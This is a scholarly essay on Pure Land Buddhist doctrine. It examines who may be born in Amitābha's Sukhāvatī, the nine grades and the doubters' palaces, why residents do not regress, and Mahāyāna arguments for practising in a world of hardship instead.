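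The same problem affects the teaching that residents hear at will. Śākyamuni mentions only religious sounds in the ponds, and he does not say what would happen if a bather wished to hear something else. A pond that grants wishes helps people to practise only if they already wish for the right things, and otherwise it would work much like the gods' lake.

The tenth vow covers every human and god in Sukhāvatī, including people who have brought their ordinary desires with them, so the lack of attachment there cannot depend on all the residents being advanced already. Being advanced could explain why jewels leave some bodhisattvas unmoved, since those who have no thought of possession have also extinguished their evil passions. But if this were true of every resident, Sukhāvatī would be another version of the Pure Abodes, where the residents have lost their sensual desire before they arrive.

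A better answer is that Sukhāvatī's provisions support one another. In Uttarakuru, people have plenty and aren't possessive, but this isn't enough. In the Yāma heaven, teaching fails when the listeners are too excited to pay attention. People in Sukhāvatī have few occasions for greed or vanity, and they hear the teaching all day from a buddha who never leaves. The composers did not think comfort was enough, since they describe a long confinement without that teaching as the penalty for doubt. The combination of provisions makes non-attachment more believable, but it doesn't show that even a greedy newcomer would lose every thought of attachment.

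The strongest reply in the *Larger Sutra* is its account of how Dharmākara made the land. In Inagaki and Stewart's translation, he allowed no thought of greed to arise while he was practising to create it, and was "unattached to any form, sound, smell, taste, touch, or idea". He wanted little for himself and was content. The gods' lotuses grow from the gods' own merit, but the flowers of Sukhāvatī come from Dharmākara's practice, so they could affect the people who enjoy them differently. Śākyamuni also attributes the benefits of the land's great bodhi tree to the power of Amitābha and his vow.

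Buddhists who believe that good deeds can suspend a heaven in the air have little reason to deny that a buddha's practice could produce a flower that gives pleasure without causing attachment. In the *Larger Sutra*, Ānanda asks what holds up the lower heavens in Sukhāvatī if the land has no Mount Sumeru. Śākyamuni asks in return what holds up the Yāma heaven and those above it, which float in space in every world. Ānanda replies that the results of karma are inconceivable, and Śākyamuni says that the worlds of the buddhas are too.

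The reply assumes that results resemble their causes, a principle that the Buddha also states in 84000's translation. But Constant Bliss looks like a counterexample. People are reborn there because they avoided sexual misconduct with unusual care. In the Chinese version, *正法念處經*, they could look at even a painting of a woman without desire. Once reborn, they live among hundreds of thousands of singing goddesses and become insatiable, so the pleasures their restraint produced destroy that restraint.

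A defender of Sukhāvatī could answer that karma depends on intention. In the same passage, the Buddha expects people to do good because they hope for heavenly pleasures, and they get them. Dharmākara practised so that other people would awaken, and his land has the effect he intended. This answers the counterexample, but the explanation then depends on Amitābha's intention and his power to carry it out. It still does not explain what happens in the mind of someone who smells an excellent meal and wants no more of it. A believer can leave that to other-power. For a reader without that confidence, the sutras give good reasons why attachment would be weaker in Sukhāvatī than in a heaven, but not why it would be impossible.

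## Admitting and placing newcomers

Greedy people can reach Sukhāvatī, because Dharmākara does not require them to overcome their desires first. He states the terms of entry in three vows, which mostly concern what people want and whether they trust him.

### Three vows of admission

In the eighteenth vow, as Inagaki and Stewart translate it, Dharmākara promises birth in his land to anyone who sincerely and joyfully entrusts themselves to him, wishes to be born there and thinks of him "even ten times". He excludes those who "commit the five grave offenses and abuse the Right Dharma". The five offences are killing one's father, one's mother or an arahant, injuring a buddha, and splitting the monastic community.

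The nineteenth vow is for people who aspire to awakening, do good deeds and sincerely wish to be born in the land. Dharmākara promises to appear to them when they die, surrounded by sages. In the twentieth he promises that people who hear his name, concentrate on his land and dedicate their merit to being born there will eventually get their wish. In *True and Expedient Discourses*, Yan (2022) classes the eighteenth vow as true teaching and the nineteenth and twentieth as expedient, or provisional. Shinran also ranked the vows this way, but Dharmākara does not rank them.

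When Śākyamuni reports that the vows have come true, he lowers the requirement further, to a single thought of Amitābha. He then sorts people into three grades. The highest grade consists of monks and nuns who do many good deeds. The middle grade consists of people who cannot leave home but keep some precepts, build stupas (monuments for relics), feed mendicants or burn incense. The lowest grade consists of those who can do little except think of Amitābha and accept the teaching without doubt. At death, the highest see Amitābha himself, the middle see an apparition exactly like him, and the lowest see him in a dream. People in all three grades aspire to awakening, so none of them goes only for the comforts.

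Hōnen explained why the condition had to be so easy to meet. According to Asai, in *Exclusion and Salvation in Hōnen's Thought*, he reasoned that if Dharmākara had required almsgiving, a rich donor such as King Śīlāditya could have entered but the poor could not. If he had required building stupas, the land would have been open to King Ashoka but closed to ordinary people.

But entry is harder than this suggests. In verses in the *Larger Sutra*, Śākyamuni says that nobody can hear the sutra without a store of good from former lives, and that arrogant or lazy people do not readily accept it. Later he calls hearing the sutra and keeping faith in it the most difficult thing of all. Much of the difficulty has moved from earning a place in the Pure Land to hearing about it and believing in it. The seventeenth vow partly remedies this by promising that buddhas everywhere will praise Amitābha's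 name. Śākyamuni still expects many arrivals. He counts sixty-seven koṭis (670 million) of advanced bodhisattvas from our world alone, and says that the lesser ones are too many to calculate.

### Ten thoughts

*A Short Essay on the Pure Land*, which Pruden translated and which tradition attributes to Tanluan, says that ten thoughts of Amitābha count only if nothing else comes between them. It compares them to the thoughts of a man crossing empty country when bandits rush at him with spears. He runs towards a river and thinks only about how to cross it. He may not get across with his clothes on, but he may not have time to take them off.

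Tanluan admits that ordinary minds are as restless as wild horses, and more restless than apes. He therefore advises people to build the habit long before they die, because a tree that leans west will fall west. He also suggests that friends agree to call on Amitābha's name for one another at the deathbed. So most people would need years of preparation for ten uninterrupted thoughts.

Some readers have doubted that Tanluan wrote the essay, and one Japanese monk of the Edo period (1603–1868) attributed it to an anonymous Japanese writer whom he considered very ignorant. Pruden replies that a manuscript from Dunhuang, in north-western China, dates from 711, and that a Chinese author who died in 627 listed the work as Tanluan's.

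There is also disagreement about what people must do ten times. In *Collected Works of Shinran*, the vow reads "saying my Name perhaps even ten times", but the Chinese word nian can mean either keeping something in mind or reciting it. In the *Contemplation Sutra*, a dying man is in too much pain to keep the Buddha in mind, so a teacher tells him to say "Homage to Amitāyus Buddha" instead. He says it ten times and is born in Sukhāvatī. Reciting is therefore enough, but the teacher offers it as a substitute for keeping the Buddha in mind, so the two were not simply the same act.

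### The people excluded

The dying man has committed the five grave offences, and Dharmākara excluded such people in the eighteenth vow. In the opening story of the *Contemplation Sutra*, Prince Ajātaśatru is another such offender because he leaves his father to die. He would also have killed his mother with a sword if two ministers had not stopped him.

The conflict is narrower than it first appears, because Dharmākara mentions the five offences in his vow together with abuse of the right Dharma. The dying man is guilty of the five offences and much else, but Śākyamuni does not say that he abused the teaching. One could conclude that only abuse of the teaching keeps people out, which would make practical sense, since someone who despised the teaching would be unlikely to call on Amitābha.

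Shandao (613–681), the most influential Chinese commentator on the *Contemplation Sutra*, did not exclude even these people. Asai explains that Shandao distinguished those who have already slandered the teaching from those who have not. Amitābha warns those who have not slandered it against doing so, but still accepts those who have. Shandao wrote that slanderers, and even people who lack the seeds of buddhahood, will all be born in the land if they "turn about at heart".

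Shandao reads the exclusion as a deterrent that Amitābha does not mean to enforce. Its weakness is that people who learn this have less reason to fear exclusion. But the form of the vow gives Shandao some support. Dharmākara leaves offenders out of his promise but does not promise to keep them out of his land, so he could admit them without breaking his word. Shandao's reading is harder to reconcile with Śākyamuni's later report, which seems to present the exclusion as a fact about who gets in.

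Hōnen usually dropped the exclusion when he quoted the vow. Asai finds it in only two places in Hōnen's works, both without explanation. Hōnen taught that if people guilty of the five offences can enter, so can everyone whose offences are lighter. When someone asked whether people might therefore do evil as they pleased, he said that parents do not abandon a child who behaves badly, but they grieve over it and detest what the child does, and that the Buddha is the same. When another person asked whether slandering the teaching was worse than the five offences, he replied only that one should not even consider it.

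Another objection concerns justice. In the *Short Essay*, Tanluan imagines a doubter who quotes a scripture comparing karma to a pair of scales, on which the heavier side goes down first, and asks how ten thoughts can outweigh a lifetime of evil. Tanluan answers with analogies. A flame as small as a bean burns up in half a day the wood that a hundred men have piled up for a hundred years. A man who cannot walk can travel a thousand li (several hundred kilometres) in a day on somebody else's boat. A child with a sword cuts a rope that a thousand men could not break.

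These examples show that a small act can have a disproportionately large result, but they do not prove that thinking of Amitābha is such an act. In the boat example, the wind in the sails carries the passenger, who contributes very little, so Tanluan clearly thinks the strength comes mostly from outside the practitioner.

### The nine grades

In the *Contemplation Sutra*, Śākyamuni divides newcomers into three grades with three levels each. Most arrive inside a lotus bud, and how long it stays closed depends mainly on how they lived. Inagaki and Stewart give the details below. A great kalpa is a full cycle of a world forming and perishing, and a smaller kalpa is a fraction of that.

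| Grade and level | Conduct in life | How long the lotus stays closed | What the newcomer attains, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest grade, highest level | Has sincere and deep faith and dedicates merit to birth there, or keeps precepts, chants Mahāyāna sutras or practises mindfulness | Not at all; arrives on a diamond seat | Insight that things do not truly arise, on hearing the teaching after arrival |
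| Highest grade, middle level | Understands the deepest teachings without dismay and trusts in karma | One night | Non-retrogression after 7 days; the same insight after 1 smaller kalpa |
| Highest grade, lowest level | Accepts karma and aspires to awakening | A day and a night | Sees Amitābha clearly after 3 weeks; the first bodhisattva stage after 3 smaller kalpas |
| Middle grade, highest level | Keeps the lay precepts and avoids the five grave offences | Opens soon after arrival | Becomes an arahant at once |
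| Middle grade, middle level | Keeps the eight precepts, or monastic ones, for at least a day and a night | 7 days | Stream-entry on hearing the teaching; becomes an arahant after half a kalpa |
| Middle grade, lowest level | Cares for parents, is kind to others, and hears of the land when dying | No closed lotus mentioned; meets two bodhisattvas after 7 days | Stream-entry on hearing them; becomes an arahant after 1 smaller kalpa |
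| Lowest grade, highest level | Does much evil without remorse but does not slander Mahāyāna sutras; calls Amitābha's name when dying | 7 weeks | Aspires to awakening on hearing the teaching; the first bodhisattva stage after 10 smaller kalpas |
| Lowest grade, middle level | Breaks precepts, steals from the monastic community and preaches from impure motives; hears of Amitābha's powers when dying | 6 kalpas | Aspires to awakening on hearing the teaching |
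| Lowest grade, lowest level | Commits the five grave offences and other evils; calls the name ten times when dying | 12 great kalpas | Aspires to awakening on hearing the teaching |

The teaching each person receives continues from what they already know. People at the middle level of the highest grade could face difficult ideas while alive, and when their lotus opens they hear only the most profound truths. Those who kept the lay precepts hear about suffering and impermanence from Amitābha at their deathbeds, then about the four truths in Sukhāvatī. They become arahants, the usual result of this standard early Buddhist course. At the highest level of the lowest grade, a dying wrongdoer hears the titles of the Mahāyāna scriptures. Seven weeks later Avalokiteśvara and Mahāsthāmaprāpta, the two bodhisattvas who chiefly assist Amitābha, explain the contents to him.

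The two bodhisattvas begin more gently with the next level down, comforting people whose deathbeds were surrounded by the flames of hell. They teach the worst offenders how to extinguish evil karma by realising the true nature of things. These people would gain little from starting with the advanced lesson, and virtuous people hardly need to learn how to extinguish evil karma.

The grades are not ranked simply by progress towards buddhahood. Middle-grade newcomers become arahants and, in this passage, do not aspire to become buddhas, but the wrongdoers ranked below them form that aspiration as soon as they have heard the teaching. A murderer starts far later than a dutiful son but aims for buddhahood, which Mahāyāna Buddhists consider a higher goal than becoming an arahant.

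The Buddha advised Visākhā to keep eight precepts for a day and a night as a way to heaven. In the *Contemplation Sutra*, this is a middle-grade practice, and a person who does it once and dedicates the merit to Sukhāvatī becomes a stream-enterer about a week after arriving there. Rebirth in a heaven does not guarantee this stage of awakening.

In the *Larger Sutra*, Śākyamuni says that Amitābha became a buddha about ten kalpas ago. If these are great kalpas, nobody at the lowest level has yet completed the longest wait and come out of the lotus. The two sutras have separate histories, so their composers probably never made this comparison.

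It is also unclear why the worst offenders should wait at all. Each time the dying man calls the name, he removes evil karma that would have bound him to rebirth for eighty koṭis of kalpas, or eight billion kalpas over ten calls. Some evil karma must remain, since the bodhisattvas still have to teach him how to extinguish it. Śākyamuni does not say what twelve great kalpas in a bud are like, though they are presumably better than the many kalpas of suffering in miserable realms that the man was about to face.

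A modern Chinese interpretation published by the website Pure Land Buddhism treats the nine grades mainly as proof that Amitābha includes everyone, good or evil. According to this reading, birth through reciting his name goes beyond all the grades. This explains why the grades extend to evil people, but gives little reason for the carefully graded waiting times.

### The doubters' palaces

In the *Larger Sutra*, people who lived good lives may also have to wait. Near the end, Śākyamuni shows Sukhāvatī to Ānanda and the bodhisattva Maitreya and asks whether they have noticed that some residents are in an "embryonic state". Ānanda says he has. These residents live in palaces a hundred or five hundred yojanas high and enjoy pleasures like those of the Heaven of the Thirty-three.

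Maitreya asks why they are there. Śākyamuni answers that they believed good deeds are rewarded and bad deeds punished, so they did good deeds to earn merit. They wanted to be born in the land but doubted the Buddha's wisdom. Because of this doubt, they spend 500 years without seeing Amitābha, hearing him teach or meeting his disciples. During that time they cannot make offerings, learn how a bodhisattva should behave or do anything else that earns merit. People with firm faith appear at once in open lotus flowers and have the same wisdom as the bodhisattvas.

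The doubters believed in the part of Buddhism that gets people into heaven, and they end up somewhere very like a heaven, with excellent housing but no teacher. Sakka ordinarily lived this way, apart from occasional visits from monks. Śākyamuni regards it as a loss for the doubters, because they are so close to a buddha they cannot see.

Śākyamuni explains the doubters' situation to Maitreya with a simile. A wheel-turning monarch has a chamber adorned with seven kinds of jewels, with curtained couches and silk banners. When princes offend him, he has them taken there and bound with gold chains. They get food, clothes, flowers, incense and music, and live as well as the monarch himself. Śākyamuni asks whether the princes would enjoy this, and Maitreya says no, they would look for somebody powerful to help them escape. The doubters likewise "receive no punishment or ill treatment even for a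 single moment", but they are distressed because they cannot see the Buddha or cultivate virtue.

Śākyamuni says both that the doubters enjoy heavenly pleasures and that they do not enjoy living in the palaces. Both can be true if the pleasures are real but the doubters want something else more. In the *Short Essay*, Tanluan goes further, saying that they do not regard their surroundings as pleasure at all and that they suffer because they cannot see the Buddha.

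This suffering serves part of the purpose that Vasubandhu assigned to pain. The doubters are not in physical pain, but they miss the teaching enough to want to leave a palace. They can miss it because they chose Sukhāvatī for the sake of awakening, or at least knew who lived there. A doubter who cared only about music and furniture would have no reason to leave. Śākyamuni does not discuss that case.

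The palaces are also hard to reconcile with the thirty-ninth vow, since the distressed doubters do not seem to have the happiness of an arahant that it promises. Later Buddhists often put these doubters at the edge of the land. Amida-ji Retreat Temple Romania (2019), a Shin temple, lists several names for their condition: the Border Land, the Realm of Indolence and Pride, the Castle of Doubt and the Womb-Palace.

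Tanluan calls the place where doubters are born a "remote area" and connects it with the border region, one of the eight births unsuitable for practice. He says the doubters have the same difficulty for 500 years, because they cannot see or hear the Buddha, his teaching or his community. But he does not count their birth among the eight, since it eventually leads them to all three. "Womb" is also a figure of speech, because nobody in Sukhāvatī has a mother. It means that these newcomers are not fully formed and are in the dark.

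In his account the pleasures are like those of the Tuṣita heaven, whereas the standard *Larger Sutra* compares them to those of the heaven of the Thirty-three. The standard comparison fits better, because the doubters have no teacher and Maitreya is supposed to teach in Tuṣita.

### How the confinement ends

Śākyamuni says the doubters can leave when they recognise the faults of their former lives and deeply repent. They may then go to Amitābha, make offerings to him and visit other buddhas. But he also says they must pass 500 years in the palaces, and he does not explain whether repentance can shorten this. Tanluan places the repentance at the end of the 500 years, so in his view the term is fixed. The standard text can also be read as allowing them to leave earlier, because Śākyamuni says those who repent can leave "as they wish".

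If the 500-year term is fixed, confinement in the palaces is a punishment. If repentance ends it, the doubters are confined by their own doubt, and 500 years is roughly how long people take to overcome it. The second interpretation fits the simile less well, since a prince cannot remove gold chains by changing his mind, but it fits the rest of the passage better, because Śākyamuni insists that nobody is punishing the doubters.

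It is harder to see how they come to repent, since no teacher tells them what they did wrong. They may work it out from their own distress. In another account on the website Pure Land Buddhism, doubters remain inside a tightly closed flower until Avalokiteśvara, the Bodhisattva of Great Compassion, comes and clears away the obstruction. The flower then opens, and companions take them to join Amitābha's assembly. This resembles Maitreya's answer that the princes would look for somebody powerful to get them out.

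Doubters are a different group from the people in the nine grades. Tanluan treats them as a separate type, outside the three grades of the *Larger Sutra*. In the *Contemplation Sutra*, Śākyamuni never gives doubt as the reason for a closed lotus, and even people with deep faith in karma may wait a night. The waits also differ in length. A doubter's five hundred years is five days in the time of the Thirty-three, and almost nothing beside twelve great kalpas. A respectable doubter therefore has a much shorter wait than a repentant murderer, but a far longer one than someone who kept the precepts for a single day and had no doubts.

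## Preventing relapse, and the case for hardship

Many people arrive in Sukhāvatī with most of their faults. Dharmākara nevertheless promises that nobody will fall from his land, and makes several vows to prevent it. Some Mahāyāna Buddhists doubted that such a safe place was best for a bodhisattva. They argued that a bodhisattva gains more merit, and does more good, in a world where people are in trouble.

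### What the vows guarantee

In the second vow, Dharmākara promises that humans and gods in his land will not fall back after death into the three miserable realms. This alone would not bring anyone to awakening, since a person could avoid those realms for ever and still keep being reborn in the heavens. The eleventh vow is stronger because it promises that everyone in the land will live in "the definitely assured stage", in Inagaki and Stewart's translation, and reach nirvana without fail.

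The fifteenth vow gives the residents unlimited lives, unless they choose shorter ones because of vows of their own. Gods fall when they die, so unlimited life removes the usual occasion for falling. The second vow, which prevents rebirth in hell, therefore seems to matter only for residents who choose shorter lives. Some will have vowed to help beings elsewhere and may end their lives in Sukhāvatī early to do so, and the second vow protects them when they leave.

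Dharmākara makes a similar exception in the twenty-second vow. He promises that bodhisattvas who come to him from other lands will reach the stage one life away from buddhahood. He exempts those who would rather leave the safety of his land to travel from world to world, serving buddhas and teaching as many beings as there are grains of sand in the Ganges.

In *The Larger Sutra on Amitayus*, as translated by Inagaki (2000), Śākyamuni says that the eleventh vow has come true because the land contains no beings "destined to adverse conditions" and none "whose destinies are uncertain". He is using an old division of beings into three groups. In the Abhidharma, people who have reached a stage of awakening are certain of liberation, those who have committed one of the five grave offences are certain of hell, and everyone else is undecided. This explains little, since he is only saying that everyone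 is in the first group because nobody is in the other two. But it shows how much Dharmākara is offering. A repentant murderer who reaches Sukhāvatī gets a security that early texts reserve for stream-enterers and those above them.

In *Sanskrit Antecedents for the Expression ‘Pure Land’ and Its Related Cosmology*, Jenkins compares this security with that of the Buddha's disciples, who, unlike ordinary people, do not fall from heaven. The disciples are safe because of what they have already understood, whereas newcomers to Sukhāvatī are safe before they gain understanding.

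Strictly, non-retrogression concerns the path to buddhahood. *Characteristics of Pure Land Buddhism*, a web page from a present-day Chinese school, lists three kinds: in position, in practice and in thought. On the usual explanation, someone with non-retrogression in position never sinks back from the rank of a sage to that of an ordinary person. Someone with the second kind never gives up working for others to become an arahant instead. With the third, the mind never strays from buddhahood. A bodhisattva who settles for becoming an arahant has therefore regressed, even though he has escaped rebirth.

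According to the *Smaller Sutra*, everyone born in Sukhāvatī has reached non-retrogression, and many have only one life left before buddhahood. This does not fit well with the nine grades of the *Contemplation Sutra*, where some newcomers reach non-retrogression only after a wait and the worst offenders only begin to aspire to awakening when their lotuses open. Some Chinese writers recognised a fourth kind, non-retrogression of place, which means that a person will not fall from the land into a worse one. It would apply even to someone who may have attained nothing yet, such as a murderer still inside his lotus.

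### Five reasons why nobody falls back

The *Ten Doubts about the Pure Land*, a short Chinese treatise of questions and answers, explains more fully why residents do not regress. Tradition attributes it to Zhiyi (538–597), who founded the Tiantai school. *How Is There Non-Retrogression In Pure Land?* (2014), Shen Shi'an's translation of the sixth doubt, still names him as the author. The Japanese monk Shōshin questioned this in 1207 because the treatise quotes two works that had not been translated into Chinese by the time Zhiyi died. In *The Ching-t'u Shih-i-lun*, his translation of the whole treatise, Pruden follows the modern scholar Satō Tetsuei, who dates it between 695 and 774.

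In the sixth doubt, the questioner grants that ordinary people can reach Sukhāvatī. But wrong views and the three poisons (greed, hatred and delusion) arise in them constantly, so he asks how they can stop regressing as soon as they arrive. The unknown writer gives five reasons:

1. Amitābha's compassionate vow holds them.
2. His light always shines on them, so their aspiration to awakening keeps growing.
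3. The waterfowl, the trees and the wind teach suffering and emptiness, and people who hear them stay mindful of the Buddha, his teaching and his community.
4. Their companions are all bodhisattvas. No evil spirits trouble them from outside, and no poisons arise within.
5. They live as long as the buddhas and bodhisattvas do.

The first two reasons depend on other-power, so a reader who doubts Amitābha's vow will not accept them. The third and the first half of the fourth are easier to accept. Sakka forgot the teaching because nothing around him reminded him of it, and most people behave better in good company.

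The second half of the fourth reason comes close to assuming the answer. The questioner asked how people could be safe when the poisons constantly arise in them, and the *Ten Doubts* replies that in Sukhāvatī the poisons do not arise. In his introduction to Ou-i's *Mind-Seal of the Buddhas* (1996), the translator J. C. Cleary makes a milder version of the same claim, that birth in the land frees people from the defilements that block the path here and that they then continue to progress under Amitābha's guidance. Neither text explains how the defilements end. The *Ten Doubts* may mean that they die out when nothing provokes them, but that would take time, and the question was about the moment of arrival.

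The fifth reason, long life, depends on the other four. Baka had an enormously long life, and he only came to believe that he would never die. The writer argues that anyone who practises for so long must eventually attain the insight that things do not truly arise, but this is convincing only if nothing undoes the practice in the meantime.

In the fifth doubt, the writer describes the alternative, which is to practise in our world by one's own power. He cites a scripture that divides this part of the path into ten "abodes". A bodhisattva who practises without interruption for ten thousand aeons reaches the sixth abode, and non-retrogression comes only with the seventh. The writer also gives five difficulties of practising here:

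- Non-Buddhist ideas of goodness confuse the bodhisattva.
- Evil people destroy the merits of others.
- Perverted good karma spoils a pure life.
- People who seek only their own liberation get in the way of great compassion.
- Those who rely on their own strength are like a lame man who walks a few li a day in great pain.

Most of these have little to do with hunger, illness or violence. The writer thinks our world is bad for practice mainly because so much in it leads people astray.

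### A day here against a hundred years there

In the *Larger Sutra*, however, Śākyamuni tells Maitreya that practice in our world earns more merit. He says that strictly keeping the precepts of abstinence here for one day and night, with an upright mind, earns more than doing good in Amitābha's land for a hundred years. He adds that ten days and nights of good conduct here surpass a thousand years of it in the buddha-fields of other directions.

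Both comparisons come to 36,500 to one, ignoring leap days. Yet Śākyamuni says that nobody in Amitābha's land commits "even a hair's breadth of evil", while a few people in the other lands do. If he were measuring the effect of temptation exactly, the two ratios should differ. The figures are better read as a forceful way of saying that good conduct is worth far more in this world.

He explains that in those lands everything comes to people naturally, so they have no reason to do wrong. In our world, people have to work hard for what they want. They try to deceive one another, their minds are troubled and their bodies exhausted, and they "drink bitterness and eat hardship". Someone who keeps the precepts in these conditions has overcome temptations that the residents of Sukhāvatī, like the people of Uttarakuru, do not face.

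The surviving Sanskrit text does not contain this comparison. It comes near the end of the discourse on the five evils, which Harrison and colleagues regard as almost certainly a Chinese addition. Nonin (2011) revisited the question of its Chinese origin in *Was the Passage on the Five Evils ...*. Work on the oldest Chinese version also suggests that its translator wrote freely. Xiao (2021) argues that he largely compiled it himself, and *Women in the Pure Land* (2014) attributes to him the references to precepts of abstinence in two of the version's vows. Śākyamuni recommends precepts of this kind in the comparison. The passage is therefore poor evidence for what Indian Buddhists thought of Sukhāvatī, though East Asian Buddhists read it as the Buddha's own words.

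Even in the Chinese text, Śākyamuni does not conclude that people should stay in this world. Earlier in the same conversation, he tells Maitreya's audience to practise hard because this life is short, and to aspire to be born in Amitābha's land, where they will have endless bliss. The comparison gives them a reason to start now, since someone who expected to reach Sukhāvatī might otherwise put off practising until he arrived.

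Śākyamuni also sees an advantage in the absence of temptation, even though it reduces the merit of a good act. He says that gods and humans in the buddha-fields are easy to teach because they naturally do good, while living among the five evils is extremely painful for him.

Merit is also not enough for awakening, or the gods, who have plenty of it, would have awakened long ago. A slow rate of earning merit in Sukhāvatī therefore does not prove that people awaken slowly there, and other passages suggest the opposite. In the *Contemplation Sutra*, a person who has kept the precepts for one day becomes a stream-enterer about a week after arriving. In the *Larger Sutra*, Śākyamuni says that bodhisattvas in the land of a buddha called Splendid Flower can learn in seven days teachings that normally take great bodhisattvas a hundred thousand koṭis of aeons.

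### Hardship in the *Vimalakīrti*

The case for hardship has good Indian evidence in the *Vimalakīrtinirdeśa*, whose hero, Vimalakīrti, is a rich layman with a deeper understanding than the Buddha's monks. In the tenth chapter he obtains food from a distant world where everything is made of perfume. The bodhisattvas there sit under scented trees, and the smell alone puts them into deep concentration, so their buddha never needs to speak. When some of them come to visit our world, their buddha tells them not to despise it and to leave their perfume behind so that people here do not become intoxicated.

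The visitors ask how Śākyamuni teaches. Vimalakīrti answers that people in this world are stubborn, so Śākyamuni has to use strong language. He tells them about the hells and about which acts lead to which results, much as a trainer has to hurt a wild horse or elephant before it will obey. The visitors are astonished that a buddha would put up with this, and that bodhisattvas would choose to be born in such a place.

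Vimalakīrti agrees with them about the bodhisattvas. He says that a bodhisattva does more good for others in a single life here than in a hundred thousand aeons in the world of perfume. He then lists ten good practices that exist here and not in pure lands. The first six are the six perfections, the main virtues a bodhisattva trains in, and he pairs each with people who lack something. A bodhisattva wins over the poor by generosity, the immoral by good conduct, the angry by patience, the lazy by effort, the distracted by meditation and the foolish by wisdom. Another of the ten is teaching people how to escape the eight situations unsuitable for practice.

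Vimalakīrti's argument differs from the one in the *Larger Sutra*, where good conduct earns more in this world because it is harder. He is thinking of the people who need help. However advanced a bodhisattva becomes in the world of perfume, he cannot give to the poor if nobody is poor. He also cannot practise patience if nobody harms him. Śāntideva, an Indian monk of about the eighth century, remarked that beggars are easy to find but people who do us harm are rare, so we should value an enemy like a treasure found in our own house.

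Vimalakīrti's argument is a reason to go where people need help while they need it. It does not show that poverty is good, since a bodhisattva gives to the poor so that they will stop being poor. The residents of Sukhāvatī can go where they are needed, because Dharmākara's vows let them travel and even leave for good. Vimalakīrti's argument therefore counts against staying in a pure land for ever, but not against training there and then going to work elsewhere.

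The rest of the sutra supports this interpretation. Immediately after the list, the visitors ask what a bodhisattva must do to pass safely from our world to a pure land after death. Vimalakīrti gives them eight conditions, without telling them that it would be a mistake to go. The conditions include helping others without expecting anything back, not envying their gains, and examining one's own faults instead of theirs.

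Later the Buddha reveals that Vimalakīrti came to our world from Abhirati, Akṣobhya's pure land. Śāriputra (the Sāriputta of the Pali texts) is amazed that anyone would leave it for a world so full of faults. Vimalakīrti asks him why the sun rises over our continent. Śāriputra says it rises to give light, and Vimalakīrti replies that bodhisattvas enter impure lands for the same reason. The best-known defender of hardship in Mahāyāna literature had already lived in a pure land, although the Buddha does not say how much of his wisdom he gained there.

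### The bodhisattva who chose an impure land

The *Karuṇāpuṇḍarīka*, or "White Lotus of Compassion", presents pure lands less favourably. It retells Amitābha's origin but gives him a smaller part, so whoever composed it probably knew the *Larger Sutra*. In this version, the future Amitābha is King Araṇemin, who lives in the time of the buddha Ratnagarbha. His chaplain, Samudrareṇu, persuades him, his sons and many others to aspire to buddhahood. The king vows to have a pure land, and Ratnagarbha predicts that he will become Amitāyus. Most of the others also choose pure lands or better times.

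Samudrareṇu notices that nobody has offered to help people who live in a corrupt age, when life is short and passions are strong, and who have committed the five grave offences or abused the teaching. Dharmākara excludes these people in the eighteenth vow. Samudrareṇu, the future Śākyamuni, makes a long series of vows to become a buddha in their world. Ratnagarbha compares the other bodhisattvas to ordinary flowers and Samudrareṇu to a white lotus.

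The sutra also lists signs that a bodhisattva is slack, including wanting a pure land, wanting to work among pure-minded people, and wanting an unlimited life as a buddha. Dharmākara asked for all three. Jenkins cites a line in the Sanskrit in which a greatly compassionate bodhisattva goes to an impure buddha-field. He also takes the "blow-back" from followers of Śākyamuni as evidence that Amitābha was popular in India, since they would not have needed to argue against a cult without followers.

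The *Karuṇāpuṇḍarīka* answers an embarrassing question for those followers. If a buddha purifies his field during his career as a bodhisattva, Śākyamuni seems to have done this badly. The sutra says he could have had a pure land but chose ours out of compassion. The history of the idea is still uncertain. *Women in the Pure Land* reopens the question of how the *Karuṇāpuṇḍarīka* is related to the oldest version of the *Larger Sutra*. It adds that scholars disagree even on the number of vows in the Chinese translation, because the vows are so indefinite in form.

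The criticism is strong, but it concerns where a buddha should work, whereas someone who hopes to be born in Sukhāvatī is deciding where to learn. Samudrareṇu's courage is no reason for a beginner to refuse a good teacher. Dharmākara is also not obviously less compassionate than Samudrareṇu. He promises that beings in other worlds will benefit from his light and name, and later Buddhists found ways to admit even the people he had excluded. Both bodhisattvas try to help the same people, Samudrareṇu by going to them and Dharmākara by making a place where they can come.

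### Why beginners should leave first

The *Ten Doubts* opens with the moral objection to seeking birth in the Pure Land. Bodhisattvas are supposed to be compassionate, so they should want to be born among suffering beings. On this view, anyone who seeks the Pure Land is abandoning everyone else for their own comfort.

The writer replies that there are two types of bodhisattva. Those who have practised for a long time and have gained the insight that things do not truly arise can and should live in our world and help people. Beginners should stay close to a buddha until they have this insight.

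He describes what happens to a beginner who vows to stay here and save others. The defilements of this world are strong, and the beginner has nothing to resist them with. Sights and sounds distract him, and he falls into the miserable realms, where he can save nobody. If he does better and is born human, his generosity and good conduct may make him a king or a minister with unlimited wealth. But he does not trust the spiritual guides he meets. He becomes greedy and lazy, commits many offences, and goes to hell for countless aeons. When he gets out, he is born poor, meets no guide, and goes back to hell.

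This account weakens the case for hardship, because beginners who choose our world for its difficulties may lose them by practising well. Their good deeds earn merit, the merit makes them rich or takes them to heaven, and they then have the same problem as the gods.

The writer adds several comparisons. In one, two men each see a relative drowning. The man who jumps in without any means of rescue drowns along with his relative, while the man who fetches a boat survives and saves his. In others, a small child who leaves its mother may fall into a well or die of thirst, and a young bird hops from branch to branch until its wings have grown. Once the beginner has the insight, he returns to the three spheres "riding on the boat" of that insight and rescues people there.

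The writer credits most of this to the *Treatise on the Great Perfection of Wisdom*. Pruden reports that in 1738 the Japanese monk Hōtan denied that the passages were in the *Treatise*, and that his critic Soboku replied that the writer was paraphrasing. Another quotation is real but oddly chosen. To show that beginners cannot help others, the writer quotes the *Vimalakīrti* as saying that a person who cannot cure his own illness cannot cure anyone else's. In the sutra, Vimalakīrti is warning Ānanda not to tell people that the Buddha is ill, because rival teachers would make this remark about the Buddha. The argument may still be sound, but the *Vimalakīrti* does not support it.

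The *Treatise on the Great Perfection of Wisdom* contains a better example, which the writer does not use. Śāriputra had once followed the bodhisattva path for sixty aeons when a beggar asked him for one of his eyes. He offered money instead, but the beggar insisted, so Śāriputra took out the eye and gave it to him. The beggar smelled it, spat on it, threw it on the ground and stepped on it. Śāriputra concluded that such people were too difficult to save, and decided to seek only his own liberation.

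Vimalakīrti would call the beggar an opportunity to practise patience, and for a bodhisattva who was ready, he would have been one. But Śāriputra was already very generous, and the meeting still ended his career as a bodhisattva. A trial strengthens only those who pass it, and beginners are the least likely to pass.

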